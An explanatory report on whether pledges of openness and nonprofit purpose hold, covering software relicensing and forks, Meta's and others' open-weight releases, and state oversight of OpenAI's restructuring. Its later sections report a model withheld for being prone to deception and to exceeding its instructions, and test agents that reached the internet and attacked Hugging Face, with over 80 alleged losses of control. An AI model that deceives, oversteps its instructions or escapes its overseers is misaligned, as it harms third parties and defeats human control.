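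MongoDB's case is more typical than Valkey's. Of the roughly 18 projects that vendors had relicensed since 2018, Foster could find only five with a lasting fork, all of them relicensed by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. Besides the legal right to fork, a lasting fork needs a company that would lose so much under the new terms that it will pay programmers for years to avoid them.

A company can also restrict access without changing the licence. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes how Perforce, which owns the configuration tool Puppet, kept the code under the Apache licence but slowed public releases, so the open version fell behind the commercial one. Users responded with a fork called OpenVox in January 2025.

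The same authors describe Linkerd, a networking tool that belongs to CNCF, the foundation that also hosts NATS. Every maintainer worked for one company, Buoyant, which in 2024 reserved the stable, ready-to-run releases for its customers. The project had a neutral owner and an open licence throughout. Someone relying on a foundation should therefore check who employs the maintainers as well as who owns the name.

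### Whether forks brought the companies back

Breaking a pledge should hurt a company more if its users can leave easily, and in the invented example at the start, a well-funded fork was enough to preserve the pledge. But the prospect of a fork did not stop any of the three companies from relicensing. Elastic expected one. Redis went ahead although outsiders were writing more than half of its commits and the forks OpenSearch and OpenTofu already existed. However, these cases come from a list of companies that relicensed, which leaves out any company that gave up the idea for fear of a fork. The threat may therefore work more often than one would infer from the list.

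The evidence that a fork made Elastic return to an open-source licence is weak. The company waited three and a half years to return and had lost hardly any outside contributors. Elastic says the fork solved its problem, because Amazon now sold a different product under a different name. The licence change may not be the only reason for that, since the two companies also settled their trademark lawsuit in February 2022. Elastic has never said that it returned because it was losing to OpenSearch.

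The case for Redis is stronger. It had lost its whole group of regular outside contributors, and it returned to open source after 13 months. Sanfilippo's post about the return does not mention the Valkey fork, but RedMonk finds it "implausible" that the fork had no role in the company's discussions. Valkey cannot have started those discussions, though, because Sanfilippo says the internal debate about the AGPL was very old and continued after Redis chose the SSPL. The fork more likely strengthened the position of people inside the company who already preferred the AGPL.

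Redis's earlier objection to the AGPL points to a further cause. When it moved its modules off that licence in 2018, it objected that the AGPL did not stop cloud providers such as AWS from selling the code as a service. The AGPL's terms were the same in 2025, but Amazon and Google had moved to Valkey and had little reason to go back, so Redis gave away much less to them by using an open licence.

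A fork can bring a company back to open source by taking its users and contributors, or by removing the rival whose free use of the code made openness expensive. Trollope's post describes both damaged community relations and an achieved goal, so it contains both mechanisms. The second does little to discipline the owner, because the company gets what it wanted from breaking the promise and then recovers the open source label.

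HashiCorp is the main counterexample to the idea that a well-supported fork brings a company back to an open-source licence. OpenTofu, the fork of HashiCorp's Terraform, has a neutral host and the support of many companies, yet Foster's 2026 chronology, which records the AGPL options at Elastic and Redis, has no such entry for Terraform. Unlike Redis, HashiCorp had few outside contributors to win back, though the same was true of Elastic. Three forked programs and two returns to open-source licensing are too few to separate the effect of the forks from those of the licence's poor reception, Sanfilippo's return or changes in the market.

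A credible fork is much better at protecting users than at deterring the company. Valkey did not stop Redis from breaking its promise, but it gave users of the BSD version an alternative within days.

### The forks in 2026

All three forks now belong to neutral foundations. Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, a few weeks after Elastic added the AGPL, and OpenTofu moved to CNCF in April 2025. Foster uses GitHub stars and copies as a rough proxy for usage and finds that people use both the originals and the forks. The relicensed programs lost some users, and they lost more when the fork started in a foundation, as OpenTofu and Valkey did. However, people can star a program without running it.

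Popular counts of a fork's contributors can also mislead. In spring 2025 the Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* quoted Olson's figure of 150 Valkey contributors, while The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* gave more than 700 about a month later. The larger number may include people whose work Valkey inherited from Redis. Foster's figure of 52 people with at least five commits in the first year is a better guide to how many people keep the project going.

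The evidence of lasting health is strongest for Valkey. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compares commits to Valkey and Redis and finds that Valkey has stayed slightly ahead since the fork, except in two months of 2025. Most forks decline soon after they start, but Valkey shows no sign of decline. Amazon and Google are RedMonk customers, but anyone can check the commit records.

The gap in active contributors between Redis and Valkey is small, usually fewer than ten people, and Sanfilippo is again one of the main contributors to Redis. Valkey also depends heavily on Amazon. RedMonk identified 30 contributors who work there, far more than at any other employer, although Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and the database host Aiven each had at least three. If Amazon stopped contributing, Valkey would survive only if the others took over much of Amazon's work.

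Leaving Redis gets harder as a customer adopts its newer features. Olson told The Stack that moving from Redis 7.2, the last BSD version, to Valkey is almost as simple as installing a patch, but that Valkey does not aim to match every Redis feature. Redis 8 added a new data type and built-in search, among other features. A customer that builds on features Valkey lacks will have to rewrite part of its software to leave, so it should decide whether to stay before adopting them.

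## Whether openness still pays the company

The prospect of a fork did not stop Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis from relicensing, so anyone relying on a pledge of openness also needs to know what the company still gains from openness. According to Riehle (2023) in *The Future of the Open Source Definition*, openness matters less to a software vendor as its product succeeds.

### Riehle's argument

A new vendor has few customers and little reputation. If it gives its program away under an open source licence, people can start using it without a sales process, and the vendor can later turn some of them into paying customers. For years, vendors kept competitors away by offering their programs under both a copyleft licence and a paid commercial one, but Riehle explains that this stopped working once the large cloud providers entered the market.

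A vendor usually relicenses after its product has matured and found a dependable way to reach buyers. By then it needs the goodwill of open source less urgently, and its venture capitalists want a better return. Riehle calls relicensing at that stage "a foregone conclusion" and expects only well-run community projects to stay open. Riehle thinks these vendors' contributor agreements and lack of outside programmers show their commercial intentions from the start, so they haven't betrayed anyone and users should expect that "payday will come, sooner or later".

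The dates of some well-known cases fit this argument. A stock market listing is a fair sign that a product has found buyers, and MongoDB changed its license 12 months after listing, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after 27. But Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, restricted parts of its platform 30 months before its listing.

"Foregone conclusion" is still too strong. Riehle names vendors that relicensed but does not count those that matured and stayed open. Elastic and Redis also returned to an open source licence, contrary to Riehle's expectation that vendor-owned software will become steadily less open. The goodwill evidently kept some value for them. RedMonk (2023) complains that vendors who call restricted code "open source" want the term's "marketing bump" along with the exclusivity of proprietary software, which suggests that the term still attracts customers.

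### Financial results after relicensing

Vendors relicense to earn more money. In August 2024 Stephens, an analyst at RedMonk, looked for signs that they had succeeded. Stephens chose MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent because they had both changed their licences and published accounts. Stephens plotted each company's revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of the licence change.

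Revenue kept growing at about the same rate after relicensing. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable yet. Stephens found no clear link between relicensing and a higher valuation.

The study covers only four companies, and many other decisions and the state of the stock market also affected their results. Confluent had published no accounts from before its licence change, so its results before and after can't be properly compared. The other three were RedMonk clients, as the study discloses. Foster concludes that relicensing "appears to not have the desired financial benefits", but this goes further than the evidence allows, because a sample this small could easily hide a substantial effect.

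Elastic's annual results illustrate the difficulty. The company reported revenue of about $428 million in the year to April 2020, $608 million in the next year and $862 million in the year after that. It changed its licence in January 2021, so the first of these increases came mostly before the change and the second came after it:

$$\frac{608}{428}-1\approx 42\% \qquad\qquad \frac{862}{608}-1\approx 42\%$$

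Elastic's growth then slowed to 24%, 19% and 17% in the three years to April 2025. The company partially returned to open source in the last of those years.

Nobody can observe what Elastic's revenue would have been under the old licence, so its accounts can't show whether relicensing made or lost it money. If competition from Amazon would otherwise have cut growth to 30% in the year after the change, revenue would have been about $790 million, and relicensing earned Elastic roughly $72 million that year. If the goodwill of open source would instead have raised growth to 50%, relicensing cost it about $50 million. Companies may also be most likely to relicense when they expect growth to fall, in which case steady growth afterwards is a success. The later slowdown does not settle the question either, because growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger.

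HashiCorp's accounts end too early for a long comparison, because IBM agreed to buy the company for $6.4 billion in April 2024, eight months after the licence change, and completed the purchase in February 2025. IBM paid $35 a share, while investors had paid $80 when HashiCorp listed in 2021. However, much of the fall in the share price came before the licence change, and IBM may have valued the company's exclusive rights to its code. The sale also shows that shareholders who sell for cash after a company breaks a promise lose nothing if customers' trust declines further, unless the buyer foresaw the decline and paid less.

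The lack of a visible financial benefit from breaking a pledge does little to protect the people who rely on it. Executives decide based on what they expect to gain, and the published results of earlier cases are too ambiguous to change many minds.

### Why open-weight models are different

An AI company can abandon openness by keeping its next model private and leaving the old weights in circulation, whereas a software vendor that leaves open source has to change the terms of a program people already use. AI users also cannot keep up by forking as easily as Redis users could. They can adapt the old weights, but they might have to pay for a large training run to match the company's next model.

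Past releases are therefore weak evidence about the next one unless the company still has the same reasons to publish. A company can also become less open by degrees. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a study of licence changes in data software, suggests that a company that cannot relicense a project may respond to commercial pressure by changing how it distributes the software. An AI company can similarly publish only its smaller models, delay publishing a model until a better one has replaced it, or attach commercial conditions. In each case it can still truthfully say that it releases open weights.

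### Meta's retreat and partial return

In a 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote, "I believe that open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also gave a business reason for openness, arguing that Meta needed the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" (quoted in TechRadar, *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*). He added that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not sell access to models. As long as that was true, Meta could keep its pledge with little loss of revenue.

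Zuckerberg had also allowed for an exception, saying that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its capabilities made publishing it irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Meta's business was changing at the same time. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Llama models had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Meta hired new researchers and prioritized proprietary models that it could charge for. It launched the first of them, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with "no weights, no license, no public release plan", according to The Creators AI's *Meta Goes Closed-Source, Mythos Gets Official, Gemma 4 Slaps*. Four months later, Meta began publishing weights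 again.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Withheld | Access through Meta's own services |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers | Published | Apache licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable series | Withheld | Access through Meta's own services |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Published | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

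Glimmer was Meta's first open model in more than a year. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) explains that Meta trained it on data generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models. The day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he called balance of power "the foundation of safety". Fortune (2026) reports that he presented Meta's openness as critical to challenging the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were getting close to the best American ones.

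Meta also said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It kept that promise nine weeks later, in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but the model was no longer its best. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and, three days before the open release, had announced its "most capable models yet" in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

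Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

The licence for Muse Spark Open is also much stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that products using the model must display "Built with Muse" and that users must accept a policy on permitted uses. By Lambert's reading, a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business earns more than $20 million a month. The licence also covers the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use it to generate training data. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta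 to pursue only egregious violations, but a large company would be unwise to rely on that.

Kitson suggests that European law may have influenced Meta, because the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. The exemption could help explain Glimmer's Apache licence, but it is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark Open, which is much larger and has commercial restrictions.

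Riehle's argument explains Meta's retreat from openness better than its return. Openness became more expensive for Meta once it wanted to charge for its models, as it does for a software vendor with an established product. But openness then became more valuable, because Chinese companies were supplying most of the strong open models. Lambert estimates that without the new releases from Meta and Reflection, another American developer, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. By publishing an older model, Meta could compete for people who build on open models without giving away its best product. Its two releases in 2026 suggest that customers can expect more open models from Meta, but not its newest ones, and not necessarily under the Apache license.

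### OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot

OpenAI's early record fits Riehle's argument well. In 2016, when the organisation was new, its chief scientist privately valued openness as a recruitment tool. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. The next year, it sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out even the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

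OpenAI published the weights of new language models in August 2025, the same week it launched its stronger, closed GPT-5 (Last Week in AI, *#219*, 2025). Like Meta a year later, OpenAI could gain goodwill from an open release while selling access to a better model. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter in favour of American open-weight models. Willison lists OpenAI among the later signatories, though signing required it to give up far less than publishing the weights of its best model would have.

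Alibaba also keeps its flagship models closed while releasing others openly. In 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights. It had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private, while publishing those of many smaller Qwen models. Counting only the open Qwen models would miss this division.

Moonshot has been more open with its leading model. In July 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, which some commentators were calling the best model in the world, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* judged that K3 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models but generally did not match them. In October, Lambert still ranked K3 ahead of every American open-weight model.

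Openness may pay Moonshot because the company is still behind the American leaders. Developers can buy the best closed model elsewhere, but open weights let them run and adapt Moonshot's models themselves. A company can also earn money from open weights. Lambert reports that other prominent makers of open models use revenue thresholds like Meta's to negotiate a share of what hosting companies earn.

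If Moonshot caught up with the leaders, exclusive access to its best model would be worth more, so it would have less reason to publish the weights. It might also lose the choice, since the Center for AI Safety noted reports that China's government was considering limits on foreign use of the country's best models. Companies that are behind sometimes withhold their weights too. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April, and the Center for AI Safety placed even the later version 1.1 some months behind the frontier.

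### Telling safety from commercial motives

The safety case for withholding the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model is strong. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, ban accounts and repair safeguards that fail. It loses this control when others run the weights themselves, and those users can also try to train the safeguards away. Meta acknowledged part of this problem in its model card for Muse Spark Open, quoted by Lambert. The card explains that the open version had extra safety training because it might run without Meta's other protections, and it recommends that users add their own.

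Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, excerpted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source*, argued the opposite. He claimed that open systems should be safer because many people can examine them, and that well-resourced institutions could keep bad actors in check if everyone had similar models. He thought a model's harm should be judged by whether it helped people do more damage than they could with information they could quickly find online.

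That last test can justify publishing one model and withholding its successor. A model that adds little to what people can find through a web search may be safe to publish, while a later one that can plan and carry out a cyberattack may not be. A company that stops releasing weights as its models improve is not necessarily hypocritical. The test also implies that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download a stronger one. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3, so its release probably added little risk of this kind. Muse Wonder was considerably more capable, so the same argument would not automatically apply to it.

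Both safety and profit can therefore explain why Meta published its older model and kept its best one, Muse Wonder, closed. The licence terms are better evidence of Meta's motives. A ban on dangerous uses might have a safety purpose, but the revenue threshold and the requirement to display Meta's brand are commercial, because neither makes a model safer.

A safety explanation for withholding a model is more credible when the decision does not also protect the company's revenue. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 when it withheld the full model in 2019, though it could still gain publicity from calling the model too dangerous to release. A company that withholds the weights but sells access to almost anyone may sincerely want to monitor misuse, but the decision also protects its revenue. Refusing to sell access as well would be better evidence of a safety motive, because the company would give up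 that revenue.

The best evidence would be a written standard that the company adopted before knowing which models it would block, and that someone outside management applied. According to Axios, Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. Meta reported in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its safety framework. An assessor should look for results from the same tests, under the same conditions, for Muse Wonder. If Muse Wonder would also be safe to publish by Meta's criteria, Meta is keeping it closed for a reason other than safety.

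## Whether anyone can enforce a nonprofit's purpose

Meta could keep its best model closed without anyone's permission, because its pledge of openness was only a statement of intent. A nonprofit's promise to serve the public is harder to drop, because its founders write a charitable purpose into its articles of incorporation, and the law then limits how later managers can use its money and property. When OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control of the business in 2024, it had to negotiate with the attorneys general of two states.

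### What the law requires and who can enforce it

A nonprofit may make a profit, pay reasonable salaries and own ordinary companies. But it has no owners, and it may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. It must also use its assets for its charitable purpose. If it sells a business, it has to get a fair price and spend the money on that purpose or, with a court's permission, on a similar one.

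A nonprofit's purpose can be quite narrow. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court considered a nonprofit that had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the nonprofit had to keep using its assets mainly to run a hospital, even though the clinics were plainly charitable. By the same logic, a nonprofit that exists to develop a technology safely can't necessarily hand over the technology and give grants to schools instead.

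Enforcement is the weak point of a nonprofit's purpose. Shareholders in an ordinary company can sue its directors and have a financial reason to do so. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue, partly because courts fear endless litigation from a public that may number in the millions. Instead, the state attorney general sues on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

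There are a few exceptions. A nonprofit's directors can often sue, as can its members if it has any. Donors may be able to enforce conditions they attached to a gift, and California's attorney general can authorise someone else to bring a case. Customers and employees normally cannot sue. The chance of enforcement, p in the inequality at the start, therefore depends mostly on whether one elected official has the staff, information and will to act.

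### Blue Cross of California and CareFirst

American health insurers tested these rules in the 1990s and 2000s. Many Blue Cross plans had operated as nonprofits with tax advantages, and their managers later wanted to raise money from investors so they could compete with commercial insurers.

Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public in 1993. Because the parent was still legally a nonprofit, its managers argued that it had not converted and owed charity nothing extra. Consumer groups and legislators objected. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, eventually decided that the whole value of the business belonged to charity because a nonprofit had built it. In 1996 the company completed its conversion and gave about $3 billion to two new foundations,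 the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

CareFirst, the Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, agreed in 2001 to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint. The final price was $1.37 billion, which would have gone to the public. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, blocked the deal in March 2003. He found that the board had not shown the price to be fair, had run a flawed sale and had neglected the company's nonprofit mission. Executives also stood to receive large bonuses from the deal. Larsen rejected CareFirst's argument that it needed capital to keep up with national rivals. The legislature then strengthened the nonprofit mission in law and had most of the Maryland directors replaced. CareFirst is still a nonprofit and one of the largest insurers in its region, so its claim that it had to convert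 looks weak in hindsight.

California protected the money but let the business become for-profit, while Maryland kept the business nonprofit. Money is a reasonable substitute for a nonprofit health insurer because a foundation can use it to pay for clinics and research. It is a poor substitute when the nonprofit's purpose is to control how a company develops a dangerous technology, because grants cannot restore the power to stop a release.

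In both states, a specialised regulator also had legal authority over the insurers and could refuse a conversion before it happened. No agency approves changes to the structure of AI companies, so in OpenAI's case the attorneys general had to rely on general charity law and the threat of going to court.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 and based it in California, so both states oversee it. They announced that it would work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

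In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of principles, in which it said its main duty was to humanity. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing and help that project. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies.

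In March 2019, OpenAI's leaders created a company to raise from investors the billions that donors could not supply. The nonprofit kept control of the company, which capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Investors then began to make their money conditional on a new structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank in spring 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

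In December 2024 OpenAI set out a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation but no longer control it, and would run charitable programmes in areas such as health care, education and science. This was close to the Blue Cross of California model, in which charity gives up the business in return for money.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with them. Former employees, academics and charities had campaigned against the plan too, so pressure from the states may not have been the only cause. But only the two attorneys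 general could have gone to court without first having to prove a right to sue.

### What changed in October 2025

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025 in a recapitalisation that replaced OpenAI's capped investments with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

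The Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, that carries the right to choose the company's directors.

Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the old rules the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after everyone else reached their caps. Let V be the total value that the company eventually produces for all its holders, and C the most that everyone except the nonprofit could receive. In this simplified picture the nonprofit used to be due V − C, or nothing if V was below C. It is now due 0.26V. The two are equal when

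$$V - C = 0.26V \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad V = \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35\,C$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI produces less than about $1.35 trillion, the Foundation is better off with its shares than under the old rules. If OpenAI produces $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $1.3 trillion instead of the $4 trillion it would have received under the old rules. This leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap, and any dilution from later share sales, which would widen it. It also assumes that OpenAI could have raised enough money to become as valuable with the caps in place, which its investors evidently doubted.

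The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on the returns from an extreme success, the outcome OpenAI had designed the caps for. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the transaction, and neither state objected to it.

### The conditions the states set

California put its conditions in a memorandum of understanding, which the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI the day before the recapitalisation. Delaware's are very similar. The most important ones are these:

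| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Directors decide what the mission requires |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds | The committee's proceedings are confidential |
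| Structural changes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue most kinds of shares that can vote on directors | Nearly the same people sit on both boards |
| Notice | The Foundation must tell California 21 days before it consents to a change of control, of mission or of its rights over directors | California gets a warning, not a veto |

The rule on safety is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty, because OpenAI's directors may not consider profit when they deal with safety and security. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, which requires revenue and therefore releases. Under the rule, that director could still approve a risky model if the reason was the mission rather than shareholders'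 profit.

The committee's power is more concrete. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The states made that authority harder to take away, since the Foundation must now give California advance notice of any material change to it.

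OpenAI's 2018 charter, which contains the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, has less protection than the mission statement. The company must publish the charter and has agreed that it describes the principles the company will use, but the memorandum does not list it among the documents that the company can amend only with the Foundation's approval.

The memorandum is fairly durable. OpenAI cannot end it without the written consent of Attorney General Bonta, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides any disputes. Bonta agreed not to object only if the information OpenAI had given his office was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. However, the only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so members of the public have no obvious way to enforce it.

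An attorney general also has interests besides the charity's. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue in California. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta lists three achievements: charitable assets will serve their intended purpose, OpenAI will prioritise safety, and it will stay in California. The last does nothing for humanity as a whole, and a company has bargaining power if it can threaten to leave.

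### Whether OpenAI met the one-year deadline

Both states gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. For most of that year Kolter was the only one. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

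That satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's condition, more oddly worded, required "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer was not enough, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board. If it means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano counts. The second reading fits Delaware's version and is probably what both sides intended. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the deal's first year, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

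Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a compliant director. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated a 15% risk over three years of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard to apply to his own committee.

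The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The memorandum does not specify what the report has to contain, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing any disagreement between the committee and the company's managers.

### Whether the committee has used its power

There is no publicly confirmed case in which the Safety and Security Committee halted a release. Fortune asked Kolter whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate one, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He said the committee could "request delays" until the company had put certain safeguards in place, which sounds milder than the states' description of a power to require them.

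The committee has become more independent since its founding. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as one of its first members, although it was supposed to advise on the safety of his own company's projects (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. The same month, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its new o1 model, but this does not show that the committee would have stopped the release.

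Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders therefore normally decide first, and the committee affects the outcome only if it disagrees with them.

The best candidate for a use of the committee's power is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes the decision as the company's own. The committee may have pressed for it in private,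 or it may not have needed to act because managers had already reached the right answer. It is equally unclear whether the committee played a part in OpenAI's pauses in training that summer and autumn.

As far as outsiders can tell, then, the committee's veto is still untested.

### What the attorneys general did next

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware also served a subpoena, about a year after it approved the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, California sued both the Foundation and the company (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development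 lacked adequate safeguards*, November 16, 2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

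The lawsuit shows that an attorney general who has approved a restructuring may still sue the company. But California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under charity law, and it could have used the same laws against a company with no nonprofit parent. They are probably easier to use, because the state can seek civil penalties without proving that the Foundation's directors betrayed their mission, a question on which courts usually give directors wide latitude.

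The complaint also casts doubt on how much the 2025 agreement helps the state learn about OpenAI. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior staff and timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, a state struggled to get answers even when it could compel them, and less adversarial meetings are unlikely to reveal much that OpenAI wants to keep quiet.

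### Musk's suit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, seeking to enforce its nonprofit purpose as one of its donors. He had helped found and fund the nonprofit, but by then he owned a rival AI company. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by turning the project into a business that enriched them and their investors. OpenAI replied that Musk had favoured a for-profit structure in 2017, as long as he controlled it.

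Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. Musk lost in May because he had sued too late. The court dismissed his claims without ruling on whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it, so the verdict does not establish that OpenAI used its charitable assets properly.

Musk said he would appeal. An appeal would first concern the deadline, so even if he won, he would probably still need another trial on the trust claim. In the meantime, the case sets no precedent on whether a company can move from a charitable purpose to a commercial one as OpenAI did.

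As the case shows, when a nonprofit becomes more commercial in stages, there is no single moment when the breach is obvious, so donors have difficulty knowing when to sue. If they sue at the first stage, a court may find that nothing improper has happened yet, but if they wait until the change is unmistakable, the time limit may have passed. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, considerably longer than most private plaintiffs have. Donors can protect themselves better by putting the purpose into a written gift agreement, with a right to get the money back or redirect it to another charity, than by relying on emails and a founding announcement.

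### Whether the Foundation's control is real

The argument that the states preserved OpenAI's purpose depends mainly on what would have happened without them. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to leave its nonprofit with shares but no control. Ten months later, the nonprofit still had the right to choose the company's directors and a committee that could stop a release, even though investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring. Few pledges in this field have survived that much financial pressure, even in part.

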